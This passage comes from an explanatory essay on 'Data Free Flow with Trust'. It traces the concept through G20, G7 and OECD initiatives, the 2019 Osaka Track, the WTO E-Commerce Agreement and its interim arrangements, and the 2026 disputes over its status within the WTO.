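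The G20's record gives this defence some support, because leaders with very different data laws kept endorsing the phrase. At Bali in 2022 they promised to "further enable data free flow with trust". Hazra and colleagues then scored each member on whether it had both acted on concerns such as privacy and security and worked to find common ground between national rules. Thirteen of the 20 members got full marks, including China, as well as India and Indonesia, which had refused to sign the Osaka declaration on data. Canada and the United Kingdom complied only in part, and no member failed. The commitment can't have required much free flow if China kept it better than Canada did.

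### The G7 and the OECD

The G7 tried to turn the phrase into a programme of work, adopting a roadmap under Britain's presidency in 2021 and an action plan under Germany's in 2022. A G7 text published by the Digital Agency (2023) lists the plan's five actions: gathering evidence, building on what national rules have in common, continuing cooperation between regulators, promoting DFFT in digital trade, and sharing knowledge about "data spaces" (common systems for exchanging data). These were commitments to study and cooperate, and none set a rule on which data a country must allow to leave.

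Japan used its 2023 presidency to give the work a permanent structure. At Hiroshima that May, the leaders endorsed an Institutional Arrangement for Partnership, with a secretariat at the OECD. The Digital Agency's *Institutional Arrangement for Partnership (IAP)* describes how officials, companies and academics form a working group for each project and pass their findings to an OECD committee, where governments decide what to do with them. Kono says it was designed this way because most of the technical expertise is outside government. The outside specialists belong to the OECD's DFFT Expert Community.

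Abe had invited China, India and African countries to make rules together. Kono writes of coordination "among like-minded countries", and the OECD's 38 members do not include China, India or any African country. A narrower group was doing the detailed work, even though DFFT had come to cover a broader range of data. ITIF (2023) supported the narrower group, arguing that a new global organisation would achieve nothing or, worse, settle on a "lowest common denominator set by China". It recommended small agreements that more countries could join later.

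The results so far are modest and practical. The Digital Agency's *第3回国際データガバナンスアドバイザリー委員会 資料* (2026), a set of slides from a March 2026 advisory committee, lists projects on making national rules easier to find and compare, privacy-enhancing technologies, international payments and health data, with another on supply chains to follow. In 2025, Japan and its partners in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) built a prototype system that collects the region's data laws and guidelines, and interviewed companies about it. A firm that wants to send data from Jakarta to Osaka would find such a tool useful, though it would still have to obey Indonesian law.

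Companies consulted for the OECD's *Moving forward on data free flow with trust* had asked for this kind of help. They wanted privacy rules for cross-border data to be transparent, predictable and coherent. The OECD has also begun to assess national laws against DFFT. Its *Maximising the benefits of cross-border data flow regulation* judges the laws of Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand to be in line with the concept, and those of Brunei, Indonesia and Viet Nam to be more restrictive. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar had no rules to assess. Such assessments require deciding what DFFT excludes, which the G20 never did.

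Privacy regulators adopted the phrase for their own purposes, and within five years a concept that had excluded personal data was largely about it. On 1 November 2024 the Global Privacy Assembly, a body of about 130 data protection authorities, passed its *Resolution on Data Free Flow with Trust* (2024), sponsored by the EU's and Germany's regulators. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted 46th Global Privacy Assembly resolution on data free flow with trust*, the resolution supported DFFT on the understanding that data would keep a high standard of protection when it moved.

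The most direct replacement for the Davos division came from a Japanese working group on data security, which published its conclusions in March 2026. Under its method, as described in the Digital Agency's slides, a company starts with a particular use of data and follows the data from collection to deletion. For each stage, it lists the laws that apply, the interests those laws protect, and the ways someone could harm those interests. It then chooses technical safeguards against each harm. A hospital sending scans abroad would ask who could identify a patient at each stage and what would prevent it, rather than having to decide once and for all whether the scans were "personal". The group accepted that some risk would remain, because demanding zero risk would discourage companies from sending data abroad at all.

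DFFT has lasted longer than most diplomatic slogans. G7 leaders reaffirmed it in a statement on AI at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, and South Africa mentioned it that September in its chair's statement after a G20 digital ministers' meeting. But governments no longer give it the prominence that Abe did. In an April policy brief, *Realizing Data Free Flow with Trust*, Tan (2025) advised the G7 to build on existing regional agreements because multilateral cooperation had become so hard.

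The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026. Their four priorities were secure AI, business adoption of AI, the digital sector's resilience and children's safety online (G7, 2026). Japan's vice-minister told them that DFFT underpinned all four, according to the Digital Agency's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' Meeting*. The ministers mentioned DFFT in one sentence of their introduction, where they also reserved governments' ability to pursue "legitimate public policy objectives". A month later, the G7's privacy regulators welcomed that sentence in their *Communiqué* (G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities, 2026) and agreed to keep discussing how personal data crosses borders and when governments may read it.

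## The Osaka Track and the World Trade Organization

The G7 and the OECD have mostly studied rules on data and recommended good practice. Abe wanted governments to negotiate the rules at the WTO, where one member can bring a case against another for breaking its promises. He argued at Davos that WTO reformers were still preoccupied with goods, and that rules for data would make the organization relevant again.

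He exaggerated a little, since the WTO's founding agreement of 1994 covers services as well as goods, and members had been discussing electronic commerce in a joint work programme since 1998. They had also temporarily banned customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads, and renewed the ban roughly every two years, according to Digital Watch's *The WTO Joint Initiative on e-commerce*. But they had not agreed on when a country may stop data from leaving, which was Abe's subject.

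Digital Watch's *Harnessing full potentials of data economy* (2019) reports that Toshiro Iijima, a Japanese foreign ministry official, later gave a more practical reason for choosing the WTO: global talks on e-commerce were already taking place there.

### The talks announced two days later

He meant the talks known as the Joint Statement Initiative, which began in December 2017 with a statement by 71 WTO members. On 25 January 2019, two days after Abe's speech and also in Davos, 76 members announced that they would negotiate rules on e-commerce. They aimed for a plurilateral agreement, which binds only the members that accept it, rather than a multilateral one, which binds the whole WTO.

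Abe therefore did not need to start his own negotiation. Iijima put the WTO talks at the centre of the Osaka Track and described the rest as support for them. Officials would build a common understanding among the negotiating members, bring in expertise from bodies such as the OECD, and discuss digital policy more broadly. Abe hoped backing from presidents and prime ministers would speed up the negotiations in Geneva.

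### The launch in Osaka

Abe launched the track on 28 June 2019 at a meeting on the digital economy, seated between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. He called rule-making on data flow and e-commerce "an urgent mission". Trump supported him and criticized Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Xi said each country must manage data in an orderly way. A senior Japanese official told The Japan Times that the government had downgraded the launch to a secondary event to avoid isolating countries still undecided.

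The Osaka Declaration on Digital Economy contains few commitments. In the official text, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *Osaka Declaration on Digital Economy* (2019), the leaders launched the Osaka Track as a process to promote "international policy discussions", including on WTO rules for e-commerce. They promised to seek a "high standard agreement" with as many WTO members as possible and to aim for substantial progress by the WTO's ministerial conference in June 2020. A day before the summit, Asia News Network's *G20 draft calls for digital economy rules within the year* (2019) described a draft calling for results by the end of 2019.

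The declaration does not contain the words "free flow" or "trust", or any promise about cross-border data or localisation. A government could sign it without changing any laws. The version in Global Affairs Canada's *Osaka Declaration on Digital Economy* (2019) is even weaker because it omits the clause on WTO rule-making. The omission is probably a copying error, since the sentence ends in a comma.

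The official list has 24 signatories. Seventeen are G20 members, including China and Russia, and the others are Chile, the Netherlands, Senegal, Singapore, Spain, Thailand and Viet Nam. India, Indonesia and South Africa are the only G20 members not on it. Kanth (2019), in *South countries reject “Osaka Track” legitimising e-com pluri-talks*, reports 50 signatories, but that seems to be the figure for the Joint Statement Initiative. By then 78 WTO members had joined the initiative, or about 50 if the EU and its member states count as one.

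Kanth also groups China with India and South Africa in the bargaining before the summit. This is consistent with China's decision to sign. Palit writes in *India ducks Digital Trade Rules at G20* that China was willing to negotiate on e-commerce but wanted more discussion before the talks took up data flows and storage. By joining, China could argue for that position within the talks.

### Why three governments refused

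Kanth's report, which the campaign group Third World Network distributed, is the fullest account of the refusers' case, though it relies heavily on unnamed participants and envoys. The refusers objected mainly to the form of the talks. All WTO members had agreed to discuss e-commerce together under the 1998 work programme, where any of them could block a decision. If some members could write rules among themselves and then bring the result to the WTO, a government that disagreed would lose much of its power to stop them.

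Supporters replied that nobody was excluding the countries that refused to join. The signatories wanted as many members as possible to take part, and Roberto Azevêdo, then the WTO's director-general, endorsed the track at its launch. Palit, a trade economist in Singapore, pointed out that joining did not mean accepting the outcome, and thought India was giving up a chance to shape the rules. These replies address the complaint about exclusion better than the complaint about consensus, because India could have argued against a clause or declined the final agreement if it had joined the talks, but it could not have stopped the other participants from going ahead.

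The countries that refused also wanted to keep their policy space, the freedom to choose their own rules for developing their digital industries. Kanth reports that many developing countries feared losing this freedom under an agreement modelled on the Pacific trade pact. Taxes were also part of the dispute. Earlier that June, India and South Africa had asked the WTO to end the ban on duties on electronic transmissions so that countries could tax imported software and other digital products.

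Palit answered that developing countries were divided. Argentina, Brazil, Turkey, Senegal and Viet Nam had signed at Osaka, and Laos and Myanmar, two of the world's poorest countries, had joined the e-commerce talks. (Palit also counts Nigeria among the signatories, but it is not on the official list.) Their participation shows that the three countries that refused did not speak for all poorer countries. But it is little evidence of whether data-flow rules would have been good for them, since the declaration contained none.

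The negotiators later made a more concrete concession. Their agreed text lets a developing country delay any provision it chooses for up to five years, and then for two more. For the first seven years, no one may bring a formal dispute against a least-developed country. This gives governments time to prepare, but a delay does little for a country that wants to keep a policy permanently.

India also stayed out because it wanted to require companies to store data locally. Digital Watch's *The G20 Osaka Data Track raises controversy* lists the possible threat to such rules among the reasons for not signing. According to Palit, the Indian government believed personal data was safe only if it stayed in the country. Palit countered that other governments also cared about security and that the Osaka Track was likely to make it a priority.

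India had reason to worry about the aims of the track's sponsors. According to Kanth, Japan, the United States, the EU, Australia and Singapore were pressing for a ban on localisation requirements. But signing would not have obliged India to repeal anything, as China and Russia showed by signing while keeping their own restrictions.

### What the refusers won

Japan could launch the Osaka Track without India, Indonesia and South Africa, but it needed them for the G20 leaders' main declaration, which all members had to accept. The three countries used that leverage, and in the declaration issued on 29 June the leaders only took note of the Joint Statement Initiative and did not describe it as a WTO negotiation. They also reaffirmed the importance of the 1998 work programme, as India, South Africa and China had asked, and of bridging the digital divide.

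According to Kanth, the same countries also obtained the sentence on respecting domestic legal frameworks. The G20 had used similar wording before, however. Abe got the leaders' support for DFFT in this declaration and support for his negotiating process in the other one, which three members refused to sign. He had combined the two at Davos, but no text accepted by the whole G20 did so.

### The American reversal

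The e-commerce talks missed their June 2020 target, and the WTO's next ministerial conference did not meet until 2022. The United States had supported Abe's plan but dealt it its greatest setback in 2023. On 24 October, USTR (2023), the office that negotiates American trade agreements, announced that the country had "removed its support" for proposals on data and source code that might not leave "enough policy space" for its own policy debates.

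CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows* lists the objectives that the Biden administration gave up: protecting cross-border data flows, banning localisation requirements, and stopping governments from forcing companies to disclose source code. CSIS dates the change to 29 October, five days after the official statement. India, Indonesia and South Africa had refused to join the Osaka Track partly to protect their policy space. Four years later the United States, home to the largest technology companies, used the same argument against the same kind of rule.

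The United States stayed in the talks, but supporters of free data flow had lost their most powerful ally. The participants finished the E-Commerce Agreement in July 2024, according to Digital Watch's *E-commerce agreement expected to move forward on an interim basis*. They left out a guarantee of free data flow and a ban on data localisation.

### What is in the agreement

The agreement's full text appears in the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026). Much of it concerns buying and selling online. A government may not reject an electronic signature or contract merely because it is electronic, unless its laws provide otherwise. Its customs authority must publish its forms online and, with some exceptions, accept them electronically. Governments must act against online fraud and spam, and may not charge customs duties on electronic transmissions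 between people or companies in participating countries.

The negotiated text has a separate section on trust. Each government must maintain a legal framework that protects e-commerce users' personal data, and should encourage ways to make different countries' privacy regimes compatible. The text mentions cross-border data transfers only in an exception, Article 25, which lets a government restrict them to protect privacy, provided its law also gives companies some generally available way to send the data.

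The agreement does even less for the non-personal data that Abe wanted to move freely. Suppose a participating government forbade its hospitals to send anonymised scans to a laboratory abroad. The laboratory's government could cite no article requiring that the transfer be allowed. If the transfer were allowed, the agreement would at least prevent the laboratory's government from charging a duty on the transmission.

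Supporters of free data flow can try again. The participants must review the agreement within two years of its entry into force, and Article 35 allows them to negotiate on new issues or those left over from the earlier talks, though it does not oblige them to reach a result.

### Why one member can keep it out of the WTO

The participants wanted to make their agreement part of WTO law. Annex 4 of the WTO's founding agreement is for plurilateral agreements, which bind only the countries that join them. But Article X:9 requires a consensus of the entire membership to add an agreement to the annex, so a single member can block it.

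Outsiders have this veto because an agreement in Annex 4 can use the WTO's committees, staff and dispute system, which belong to every member. Opponents also fear that if plurilateral agreements become easy to add, powerful countries will stop negotiating with everyone else. Supporters say a few governments are denying willing partners the use of a common institution, even though the agreement imposes no new obligations on the objectors.

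In February 2025 and again in December, the participants asked the WTO's General Council, which acts for the members between ministerial conferences, to add the agreement to the WTO's rules. Dissenting members blocked both attempts, as Reuters' *WTO introduces world’s first baseline digital trade rules* (2026) reports. Wider support might not have helped, since Bruegel's *EU policy on the World Trade Organization* (2026) notes that an agreement on investment also failed to get in in March 2026, although 129 members had approved it.

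### The way round the veto

At the same ministerial conference, in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the e-commerce group's members announced on 28 March that they would bring the agreement into force among themselves while continuing to seek its inclusion in Annex 4. To do this, they added an annex of interim arrangements, which copies the WTO's dispute procedures into the agreement and puts a committee of the participants in charge. Appeals go to arbitration because the WTO's appeals body can no longer hear them.

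The number of participants depends on how one counts the EU. The declaration lists 40, counting the EU as one. Counting its 27 member states instead gives 66, the figure in DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), a joint press release by Australia, Japan and Singapore, who lead the group. The more usual figure of 67 includes both the member states and the EU, which is itself a WTO member. The participants account for about 70 per cent of world trade.

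China is among them, and its commerce minister, Wang Wentao, called for timely implementation, according to CGTN's *Chinese commerce minister* (2026). The United States is not, even though the first Trump administration had pressed for the talks in 2017, as Kanth (2026), in *MC14*, recalls. A comparison of the official lists from Osaka and Yaoundé shows how far the coalition had changed:

| Position | Governments |
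|---|---|
| Signed at Osaka in 2019 and joined the interim arrangements in March 2026 | Argentina, Australia, Canada, China, the EU (with France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain), Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom |
| Signed at Osaka but did not join in March 2026 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Thailand, Turkey, the United States, Viet Nam |
| Did neither | India, Indonesia, South Africa |

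Chile said in June that it would join soon. The group had also gained members that were not at the Osaka launch, including Benin, Burkina Faso and Laos.

### The end of the ban on digital duties

While the group was saving its agreement, the full WTO membership lost one of its few digital commitments. The ban on duties on electronic transmissions was due to expire by 31 March 2026 unless ministers renewed it, and they could not agree at Yaoundé. Brazil opposed a four-year extension, according to Digital Watch's *WTO members form duty-free pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses*. The ban had lapsed once before, in 1999, and members revived it two years later.

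The lapse removes the WTO-wide promise not to charge duties, but it does not impose any. In May, after another deadlock in Geneva, the United States and 18 other members, including Japan, promised not to charge duties on one another's transmissions. Joseph Barloon, the American ambassador to the WTO, said his country would not wait for every member to agree. Abe had expected digital rules to settle questions about the WTO's relevance. Sabina Ciofu of techUK, which represents British technology companies, welcomed the pact but told Reuters, in a report carried by The Nation, that the failure to keep the wider ban would raise such questions.

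### Is it a WTO agreement?

On 10 June 2026 Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, sent the participants a certified copy of the E-Commerce Agreement. She had agreed to be its depositary, the official who keeps a treaty and receives governments' formal acceptances. Kanth (2026) reports in *WTO* that the organization's staff argued that international law allowed her to do so and that the WTO's founding agreement did not forbid it.

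Jane Kelsey, a New Zealand legal scholar quoted in the same article, thought the director-general was helping a group bypass the consensus rule. She argued that if members can bring an agreement into operation this way, they have no incentive to seek the consent that Annex 4 requires, and the strongest countries will decide what the WTO works on next.

The General Council discussed the dispute on 14 and 15 July. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that Pakistan had no problem with the agreement's substance but objected to the use of WTO staff and institutions without the members' approval. India asked what institutional basis the arrangements had. The United States said the agreement was "not a WTO agreement", while Singapore and China defended the arrangements. Okonjo-Iweala stood by her decision but urged the participants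 to sort out their position with the other members.

The American statement is hard to dispute, since the participants are still asking to add their agreement to the WTO's rules. Meanwhile, they expect the WTO to do more than keep the documents, a small service that the staff's legal defence covers. The agreement provides for the WTO's secretariat to service it and for the agreement's committee to report to the General Council every year. The rule that permits the director-general to hold a treaty does not settle whether members who rejected the agreement must let WTO staff help run it.

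On 24 September, the group's coordinators circulated written replies to India's questions, but the argument continued. At the General Council on 5 and 6 October, the United States again criticised Okonjo-Iweala for acting as depositary and the EU defended her right to do so, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). The meeting also ended without a decision on reviving the ban on duties, as Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports.

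### The wait for ratifications

The agreement takes effect 30 days after the 45th acceptance. The EU's acceptance will count as 27, one for each member state, so the group needs 18 others. It cannot reach 45 without the EU, because only 39 other participants had joined at Yaoundé. The target for entry into force is mid-2027, more than eight years after Abe asked for "a very fast track". Singapore's ambassador called it "an ambitious but feasible target" at a meeting in June, according to eTrade for all's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*.

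Several participants reported progress on ratification at the June meeting, but some had barely begun. The Swiss government's public consultation on the agreement opened on 14 October and will run until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler 2026, in *WTO*).
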